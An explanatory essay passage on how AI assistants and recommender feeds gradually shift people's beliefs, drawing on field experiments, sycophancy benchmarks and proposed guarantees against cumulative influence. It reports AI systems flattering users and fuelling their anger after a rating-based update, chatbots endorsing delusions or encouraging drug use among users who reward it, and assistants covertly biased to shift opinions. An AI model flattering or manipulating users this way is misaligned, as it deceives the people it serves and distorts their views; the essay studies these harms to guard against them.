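A milder form of the problem has reached the public. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI admitting that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always…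 a Genius!* reports that the company launched it because users rated it well in live trials. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's own checks on the update's individual changes had also missed their combined effect. The changes included new uses of feedback and memory. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2025) highlights on his blog, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

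User ratings reward more than flattery, though. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler et al., 2026) compared replies with equivalent content that differed in how receptive they were to the user's view. People preferred the more receptive replies, thought users would be more likely to listen to them and were more willing to seek advice from the people who wrote them. A chatbot trained on ratings might therefore learn to disagree in a way that people can accept. Tests that treat all validation as sycophancy would penalize it for this. SycoDrift, a test described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), is meant to avoid this mistake by marking whether each of the user's claims is valid and counting agreement as a fault only when the claim needed correcting.

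### Changes that users choose or learn from

People also manage what they are exposed to. Someone who notices that political videos are making them angry can skip those videos for a week. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing content strategically. It also cites a psychological theory that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change.

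*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) simulates a user with an opinion of −1 who is constantly shown content at +1. By repeatedly cutting back on consumption, the user ended each period within 0.1 of their original opinion and was better off than with either of two other strategies. The platform earned the least from this strategy because the user consumed the least. A company that maximises viewing therefore has a reason to make cutting back harder, for instance by starting the next video automatically.

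Some apparent shifts in preference are also people finding out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to estimate them from experience. Her choices may change a lot as she learns. A recommender that introduced her to jazz would have corrected her mistake about her tastes without changing them.

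In the same model, a platform could also prevent learning. Suppose the consumer expects 8 points of enjoyment from cookery and 4 from travel, but would get 6 from each. If the platform offers only programmes that combine the two equally, she expects 12 points and gets 12 on average, so she never learns that she overrates cookery and underrates travel. Her stated tastes stay the same because of what the platform shows her, and a check for changes in preference would find nothing wrong.

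Della Lena and colleagues find that people learn most when they experience one thing at a time. If a platform doesn't know its users' tastes, it slows their learning most by offering combinations built around what they already consume most. A platform that recommends whatever is popular could do this without intending to.

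## Can an effect too small to notice in one person matter across a population?

An AI system with millions of users could swing a close vote while barely changing any one user's mind. In the running example, an assistant that once moved ten million people by 1 point might turn 100,000 opponents of the law into supporters. Researchers have looked for such shifts in field experiments on social media feeds, and some have found one.

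### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, the social network X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study.

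About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so moving some of them to the algorithmic feed showed the effect of turning the algorithm on. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, and moving some of them to the chronological feed showed the effect of turning it off.

| | Stayed on chronological | Algorithm turned on | Stayed on algorithmic | Algorithm turned off |
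|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (SD) in a conservative direction. Turning it off had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of more than about 0.03 SD. Neither change affected which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

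Someone looking at any one feed would have struggled to see the conservative tilt. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, or about 15 and 17 of a typical user's first 100 posts. The researchers could measure the difference because they had more than 268,000 posts from each feed. The drop in posts from news organisations, from 27 in every 100 to 11, was easier to spot.

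Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasted because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in their chronological feeds. Those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have undone the change.

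The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this explanation. People had chosen their original feeds, so those who had picked the chronological one may react differently to an algorithm. The difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off remained after they adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured. The main result also comes from only 1,206 people, and the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 SD.

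### Why did the experiments on Facebook and Instagram find nothing?

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several larger experiments. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes one with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a chronological feed for up to three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced people's knowledge of the news but left their political views much the same.

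Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for some of them, cut the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, the size of the shift on X.

All of these experiments removed or reduced something people were already used to. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they removed the algorithm. If influence lasts (λ close to 1 in the earlier drift formula), the accumulated drift remains after the pushes end, so an experiment that only ends them will find no effect. Facebook's algorithm could therefore have shaped people's views before 2020, but the results would look the same if it had never affected them. To find out, researchers would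 need Facebook users who had not yet been exposed to the algorithm, and such people are hard to find.

Showing people less of some content does sometimes change their attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to re-rank X users' feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones at random positions for others. A total of 1,256 people completed the study.

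On a scale from 0 to 100, users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise and only just distinguishable from zero. About 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

This fits with the other results if the effect depends on the posts themselves. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from accounts a user follows, including accounts the user found through the algorithm. The browser extension demoted hostile posts no matter who wrote them and cut exposure to them by 91%. The Meta experiments changed feeds in less targeted ways.

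*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such effects last. For six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people saw either their usual feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or feeds altered by one of five algorithms. Some of the algorithms promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added reliable news. Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years in recent decades.

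### What does a shift of 0.12 SD do to a population?

Suppose views of the law follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with half the population on each side of the midpoint. If everyone moves 3 points in the same direction (0.12 SD, given the SD of 25 points assumed earlier), 4.8% of the population crosses the midpoint.

The relative change is larger at the extremes. The shift raises the share of people more than 2 SD above the midpoint from 2.3% to 3.0%, an increase of almost a third. Moving everyone slightly can therefore noticeably enlarge a group with extreme views.

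| Shift | Movement on the 100-point scale | People who cross the midpoint | People beyond 2 SD, per 100,000 (2,275 before) | People needed per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 3 points | 4.8% | 3,005 | 1,090 |
| 0.03 SD | 0.75 points | 1.2% | 2,442 | 17,400 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.25 points | 0.4% | 2,330 | 157,000 |

The last column gives the number of people a simple randomised trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. That number is about 15.7 divided by the square of the shift, so an effect a tenth as large needs a hundred times as many people. Researchers need fewer people if they adjust for what they already know about participants, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

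We couldn't detect even the largest of these shifts by checking one user, because a person's answers to the same question may easily vary by 3 points from one week to the next, and we can't observe how the same person would have answered without the feed.

A small shift in opinion can still move many people from one side of a question to the other. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) estimates that about 55 million Americans use X. If all of them moved by 0.01 standard deviations on some question, about 220,000 would cross the midpoint. Outside researchers would need about 314,000 participants to detect a shift that small. Paying each participant the $3 that Gauthier and colleagues paid for completing both surveys and staying on the assigned feed would cost more than $900,000.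 X could randomly assign that many users to a different feed at very little cost, so it might be the only one able to detect the shift.

These figures assume everyone moves by the same amount. On X, the effect seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If an influence mainly pushes people further toward the side they're already on, fewer people cross the midpoint and more end up at the extreme. People can also cross the midpoint in a survey without changing their vote, and party loyalty on X didn't change.

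### Effects that a comparison of users can miss

Experiments like these compare users who had one feed with users who had another, so they miss any effect that reaches both groups. During the 2010 US congressional elections, researchers ran an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, randomising messages that encouraged them to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* reports that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one for every thousand users in the experiment, and indirectly led another 280,000 to vote, through friends who had received them. A study that measured only the recipients' own response would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

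Ranking can also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to read. If politicians post angrier messages because anger spreads, people on the chronological feed will read those messages too. The difference between the two feeds then understates the algorithm's effect.

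Stray and colleagues similarly expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because writers would adapt to them. Their experiment also couldn't change what people saw on their phones. A larger effect is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test for it, and adding up the effects on individual users won't reveal it.

### Why doesn't one system's bias cancel out?

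People have always taken advice from biased sources, but many separate biases partly cancel each other out. Suppose 10,000 advisers have 1,000 clients each. Each adviser shifts their clients' views by 1 point, and a separate coin toss for each adviser decides whether the shift is for or against the law. The average view of all ten million clients then typically shifts by 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points.

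Now suppose that all ten million consult the same assistant, which moves each of them 1 point towards the law. The assistant pushes no one harder than before, but the average view moves by the full point, a hundred times as much. If views start centred on the midpoint with a standard deviation of 25, the assistant moves about 160,000 people across it, whereas the advisers would typically produce a net change of about 1,600.

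Biases that are only slightly alike still add up. If each of N advisers has a bias of typical size s, and the correlation between any two advisers' biases is ρ (rho), the typical bias of the average advice is

s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

With ρ = 0 this gives the 0.01 points above. With ρ = 0.1 it gives 0.32 points, and no number of extra advisers would bring it below that. Competition between AI companies therefore helps only if their models have different biases, and models that learn from much the same text may share the same ones. Human advisers aren't independent either, because they read the same newspapers and follow the same fashions. It is therefore fairer to compare the correlation among AI systems with the correlation among human advisers than to compare one AI system with 10,000 independent advisers.

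A developer can also change its assistant's bias for everyone at once. *Playing with the dials of belief* considers a change that makes assistants more soothing and hopeful in political conversations. This change might reduce anger about policing more than anger about taxes, because of how the models learned to treat each kind of complaint. A tester might still find every reply considerate. The paper adds that people outside the companies can see little of how often such changes are made or what their overall effects are.

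### Writing with a biased assistant

AI writing tools can influence opinions without arguing for anything. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side.

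People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, and those with a critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue against it. They wrote 63% of their sentences without using any suggestion and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole, so most of them didn't simply let the assistant write the post.

Participants' opinions of social media also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose writing assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one, larger than the effect of using X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks. But the researchers measured the shift minutes after a single task, and many persuasive effects fade within months. Even when the assistant contradicted participants'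 own views, only 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift.

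One reason may be that the suggestions arrive before people have worked out what they think. *Reactive Writers* (2026) combines interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had finished coming up with their own ideas, and then developed what the assistant had offered. They felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

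The researchers deliberately biased the assistants in the opinion experiments, so the results show how much influence a biased assistant can have, but not how biased ordinary assistants are.

### Could everyone come to think alike?

If many people write with the same assistant, their views may also become more similar. Suppose the assistant's position matches the population's average view, and everyone moves a tenth of the way towards it. The average doesn't change, so a survey that reports only averages wouldn't show the change. But the share of people with unusual views, more than 2 of the original standard deviations from the average, falls by more than 40%, from 4.6% to 2.6%.

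In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, described earlier, the chatbot similarly brought people with opposite leanings closer together. That is reassuring about delusional spirals, but a narrowing of opinion would look the same. Convergence is welcome when people converge on the truth, but more worrying when nobody yet knows the answer and someone with an unusual view may be right. The co-writing experiment suggests one limit on convergence, because people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions.

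The narrowing could go further if developers train new models on text that people wrote with the old ones. Qiu and colleagues, who modeled users and an AI adviser learning from each other, call this possibility the "lock-in hypothesis." If each generation of models reduced the spread of opinion by 10%, about 35% of the original spread would be left after ten generations. But people also form opinions from their own experience. If this restored 5% of the original spread in each generation, the spread would level off at half its original size instead of disappearing.

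Qiu and colleagues also looked at records of how people used GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. This is consistent with lock-in but is weak evidence for the full loop, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways and may attract different users.

The evidence is stronger for the part of the loop in which AI influences people, at least in quick judgements. In the face-judging task from Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants changed their answer 32.7% of the time when a biased AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

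### Is a shift like this manipulation?

Some people would call these shifts manipulation, however small they are. Mor Naaman, the senior author of the later co-writing study, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Parfit's harmless torturers are a reason not to dismiss the influence for being imperceptible. On accounts of manipulation that look at what an influence is for, a feed that picks posts because they provoke reactions, whether or not they give people reasons, could manipulate each user a little, even if no one at the company wanted to change people's politics.

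A study described in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) found that X's algorithm promotes posts that conflict with users' own values, perhaps because people reply to posts they dislike. If the feed does work against what its users value, it arguably wrongs each of them slightly, and a shift across the population is the sum of those small wrongs.

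Others would say the harm is of a different kind. Belén Laspra, a philosopher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says the X experiment doesn't demonstrate "massive manipulation". She sees something more structural, in which a platform's design becomes one of the conditions under which people form political opinions.

A simple model of voting shows how a population can choose worse even if no individual does. Suppose 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance of choosing the better of two policies, independently of one another. The majority will then choose the better policy about 98% of the time. If they instead all follow the same assistant, which is also right 51% of the time, each voter is as reliable as before, but the majority is right only 51% of the time because the voters all make the same mistakes. Real voters aren't fully independent even without a shared assistant, so the actual loss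 would be smaller.

The two views can both be right, but about different systems. The word "manipulation" fits a feed that exploits people's anger to keep them scrolling. It fits less well for a writing assistant whose honest suggestions have a slight bias that nobody chose, although if a million people use it, it might still seriously reduce diversity.

Whose consent matters depends on who is wronged. If only an assistant's users are wronged, the company could partly answer the complaint by telling them about the bias and letting them switch it off. But if a small shift among users decides a referendum, the result also binds people who have never used the assistant, and the users can't consent on their behalf.

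## What could be guaranteed instead of the safety of each exchange?

A developer could promise something about a person's whole history of use, or about the effect on a population, rather than promising that each reply is acceptable. Researchers have proposed several such guarantees and built tests that might support others. Each guarantee needs different measurements and fails in some cases.

### A limit on total drift

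The most direct replacement for the 1-point limit on each reply is the 10-point cumulative limit discussed earlier. It would stop the assistant at 40 whether it gave 60 replies or 6,000.

But if the developer measures from 30, the limit also counts the influence of friends and the news, which would have brought this user to 45 anyway. The assistant could then get the user back within the limit only by arguing against the law. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues considered a fixed starting point like this for recommender systems, but called it "very crude" and warned that a system that only minimised the distance from it would try to keep people's preferences static.

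The developer could instead limit the assistant's own contribution, so that this user could end up anywhere from 35 to 55. But since nobody can observe a particular user's baseline, the developer would have to compare groups of people and apply the limit to the average. An average shift of 6 points would be within the limit, even if nine users in ten didn't move and the tenth moved 60 points.

A limit that protects individuals may also be far too loose to protect a vote. If views start centred on the midpoint, with the SD of 25 points assumed earlier, and everyone moves 10 points (0.4 SD) the same way, 15.5% of users cross the midpoint. That is more than 1.5 million people out of ten million.

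### Staying close to natural change

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper also proposes a baseline that moves. A recommender would meet this guarantee if the items it got people to choose would also have suited the people they would have become without it. Let xₜ be the item a user chooses at step t, uₜ the user's preferences at that point, and nₜ the "natural" preferences they would have had by then. The distance is the sum over all steps of

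E[uₜ·xₜ − nₜ·xₜ],

where E is an average over possible courses of events and the dot products give the value of the item under each set of preferences. If a user values a video at 8 but would naturally have valued it at 3, the video adds 5.

In the simulation described earlier, this distance is 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender, 3.70 for the short-horizon one and 0.71 for the one with a penalty, so it is highest for the recommender that changed people most. But the distance rises only when users value items more than they naturally would have. A recommender that spoiled people's enjoyment of things they would otherwise have loved would lower it. The researchers therefore combine it with ordinary engagement.

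They first imagined natural preferences as those a person would have if they could see all available content and choose freely. No data on such people could exist, so they used a recommender that shows random content instead. Random content isn't selected to influence anyone, but it still moved the simulated users' preferences. Hardly anyone normally watches random videos, either. The choice of baseline matters just as much for an assistant. Suppose our user would be at 30 with no new information, at 45 with friends and the news, and at 50 after reading articles picked at random. An assistant that left them at 50 would have caused a drift of 20, 5 or 0 points, depending on which of these counts as natural.

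Even with an agreed baseline, judging by natural preferences doesn't prevent all unwelcome influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit in 2024, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never act on it without encouragement. His natural preferences imply that the AI system should push him into poetry, but he hates being a poet once he becomes one.

### A test that every version of the person must pass

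Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes a criterion called "unambiguous desirability", which avoids choosing one version of the person as the judge. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Here Θ contains every state of mind the person could reach, EU_θ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π as judged from state θ, and π_noop is the inactive policy. Every version of the person must judge having the system to be at least as good as not having it.

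The criterion permits influence that stricter rules would forbid, such as telling a traveller that their train is cancelled. This changes what the traveller believes, but every version of the traveller would want to know. The criterion also protects Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob values the first conspiracy item at −100, so he vetoes even a 1% chance of seeing it, however much the converted Bob would enjoy what followed.

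The same veto blocks good influence. If the user at 30 would hate to become a supporter of the law, the assistant may not bring that about, even with sound arguments that the user at 90 is grateful for. Each state of mind in Θ adds a possible veto, and Θ includes states that only a manipulative system would produce. If some system could teach a person to distrust all doctors, the version of the person who distrusts them can veto medical advice. Inaction always passes, because the test is whether an option is worse than inaction, and in many settings it is the only option that passes.

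Inaction can pass even when something better is available, so Carroll and colleagues choose a passing policy only if no other passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. If only inaction passes, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They compared eight objectives, including this one and variants of the two above, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

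A harmful system can also meet the criterion. Suppose a chatbot flatters a user about a worthless invention, and no policy could teach the user enough physics to see why the invention fails. Every person the user could become may then prefer the flattery. A developer would also struggle to apply the criterion, because it can survey users before and after they use a system but not the people they might have become.

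### Tests on whole conversations

Developers can already test conversations instead of single replies by having one AI model play the user and another judge the result. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns. The test covers 809 behaviours, some desirable and some harmful. In one scenario, a learner asks the model to choose between a design course and a programming course, then mentions that the enrolment deadline is close. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

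The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work without teaching anything, in only 16.3% of cases. The simulated users were trying to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The scores also measure only the models' behaviour, not its effects on people.

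In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) focused on sycophancy. A simulated user sent five messages in each of 500 scenarios, pressing the model to agree. In the scenarios aimed at sycophancy, the failure rate ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The judge cited 94% of failures after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed nearly all of them. If failures were spread evenly across the five replies, 80% would come after the first.

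The same study shows how guaranteeing one property can weaken another. When the researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell to 7.4%. But in scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged users' feelings and choices, its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt tuned for both goals cut the sycophancy rate to 24.9% without making the model colder.

*CogManip* (2026) tests manipulation itself by having 13 models talk with simulated users and an AI judge score the models' strategies. None of these tests lasts long enough to show what months of use would do. *FIGS* explicitly leaves out relationships that span many sessions. The longer test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* stops at 20 turns and doesn't cover memory between conversations.

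### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic simulated users are by having 451 people carry out customer-service tasks that simulated users normally perform. On a 0-to-100 scale of similarity to real users, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and seldom complained about mistakes, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

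Better instructions don't necessarily make simulated users realistic. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Rewriting the model's instructions changed averages like this one but left its messages easy to tell from real ones, whereas changing its weights narrowed the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap in coding and writing tasks, and finds that combining simulators with complementary behaviour reduces it.

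A test of accumulated influence needs, above all, a simulated user that changes its mind as people do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics before and after they read comments from Reddit. Six models then simulated each person. The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. In a long test, such a simulator could show a gradual drift where most real people would keep their views and a few would change them a lot.

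The models also failed when they had to invent a person's starting view. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from the view the last round produced, so the simulation moves further from any real person. Simulated users are therefore least reliable in long conversations, which is where developers most need them. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that the choice of simulator can even change which model looks more persuasive.

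A model could therefore pass a whole-conversation test and still harm real people. The chatbot that learned to encourage drug use only among the 2% of users who rewarded it would probably pass if the simulated users all resembled the other 98%. Simulations can still reveal bad behaviour, but as Li and colleagues point out, simulated distress or dependence isn't evidence of either in people. Akbulut and colleagues used human participants and attached real stakes to some decisions. Studies like this give better evidence but are much harder to continue for a year.

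### People who go without the system

A company could keep some randomly chosen people off its assistant for a year or two and compare them with users. It could then guarantee, for instance, that average support for a law differs between the groups by less than 1 point, and promise to change the assistant if the difference is larger.

Suppose the company has ten million applicants and keeps out 1% of them. If it surveyed all 100,000 people it kept out and a much larger number of users, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 0.009 SD, or a fifth of a point. In practice it would do worse, because some of the people kept out might use a rival's assistant with the same bias. If three in ten did, the measured difference would shrink by 30%, and the company would need about twice as many people to detect the same effect.

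The company could measure some of the influence that passes from users to everyone else by releasing the assistant in randomly chosen towns. This requires many more people than assigning individuals at random, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. If 1% of the variation in views lies between towns and the company surveys 1,000 people in each, it needs about 11 times as many people. To detect a 1-point effect, it would need about 108 towns (108,000 people) in each group instead of 9,800 people.

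Even then, the company would miss effects that reach every town. It should also compare how much people's views vary, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

People may reasonably object to going without a useful tool. The company could release the assistant to towns in random order, so that everyone eventually gets it, but the comparison would end once the last town had it. The company could also give everyone the assistant and switch off one feature for some people. Li and colleagues suggest varying a single memory practice or way of responding while keeping the rest similar. That would show the effect of the feature but not of the whole assistant.

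All these comparisons find harm only after it has happened. They protect later users better than the people in the experiment, unless the company starts with a small release and waits for the results.

### Making influence fade

A developer could also try to guarantee that old influence fades, which means keeping λ below 1 in the earlier drift formula. The guarantee could be, for example, that at most a tenth of any effect remains after a month.

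Clearing the chatbot's memory is the easiest step. *PersistBench* (2026) compared five models with and without stored memories of the user on 200 test cases. Without the memories, sycophancy fell substantially in all five, but about 30% of replies were still judged sycophantic. The true rate may be lower, because the AI judge was given the memories in both conditions and may have counted replies that matched the user's beliefs by chance as sycophantic.

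Fresh starts would also stop a chatbot from following its own earlier example. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest accumulated influence in the 19 users' logs described earlier was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. Similarly, in the replays by Moore and colleagues, a longer history made models less likely to discourage self-harm. But neither study tested fresh starts with real users. In the logs, users' delusional messages also influenced the users' later messages for almost as long as the chatbot's influenced its own, and a fresh start wouldn't prevent that.

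Erasing an assistant's memory can do harm too, because it removes the assistant's past pushback along with its flattery. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems after earlier conversations in which the user held a mistaken view. With one system, Zep, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8% if the assistant had previously supported the user, but 15.7% if it had pushed back.

A chatbot could instead keep its memory and check how that memory changes its answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests comparing a reply with the one the model would give without any history, which may reveal drift. It also suggests showing users which remembered details shaped a reply and letting them reduce the personalisation.

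Outside sources might help influence fade, since a user who regularly reads the law's critics has more chances to reconsider. But Li and colleagues caution against assuming that a competing view always helps, citing social media research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

None of these designs controls λ for the user. Suppose the assistant forgets everything each night. In the morning, the user says they are warming to the law, and the assistant agrees with them again. The user can still go from 30 to 90 because they remember the earlier conversations.

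### Teachers and therapists

Good teachers and therapists cause large and lasting changes, and people pay them to do so. If a therapist reduced a patient's fear of flying from 90 to 20 on a 100-point scale, a 10-point limit on change would have stopped the treatment at 80. Unambiguous desirability seems better suited to this case, since the patient wants the change beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. But the same patient might wish they had never started when they are halfway through treatment and terrified on a runway, and their objection at that point would also count as a veto.

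A developer could limit changes a person hasn't asked for more strictly than changes they have. The user might choose a goal and have someone else review their progress, while the stricter limit applied to their views on subjects such as politics. A student could then learn as much statistics as they liked without the tutor gradually changing how they vote.

Goals chosen in advance can also cause problems. In another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. She may have given in to temptation or sincerely changed her mind, and the assistant can't decide which request to follow just by checking her earlier instruction.

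### Who would keep the records?

To enforce a limit on how far each user's beliefs drift, a company would need a record of those beliefs over years and of what changed them. That record would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate the user. If it showed that praise changes a user's beliefs twice as much as evidence does, a safety team could reduce the praise, but a sales team could add more.

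Li and colleagues argue that concern about slow harms must not justify unlimited surveillance. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent, and keeping it for a limited time. Comparison groups fit these conditions best because they need only a sample of volunteers rather than a file on every user, and the company could publish the averages under a privacy budget. But if the company relied on comparison groups alone, it would have no way to notice the one user in ten thousand who is in serious trouble. Checks that run on the user's own device might find some of these users without sending their beliefs to the company, although they would still have to trust the software.

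### Keeping people as they are

A guarantee against change can cause harm. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences may encourage those thoughts, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They call this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the same method leads the system to keep him believing in conspiracy theories and to draw him back if he loses interest.

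Asking people again every year may not solve this, since someone whose views the system has held in place will probably give the same answers. A fixed limit on drift has a milder form of the problem, because it stops the assistant from helping users any further once they reach it. The developer could let users raise the limit whenever they want to hear more, but a user who has spent months with a flattering assistant may ask for more because of the flattery.
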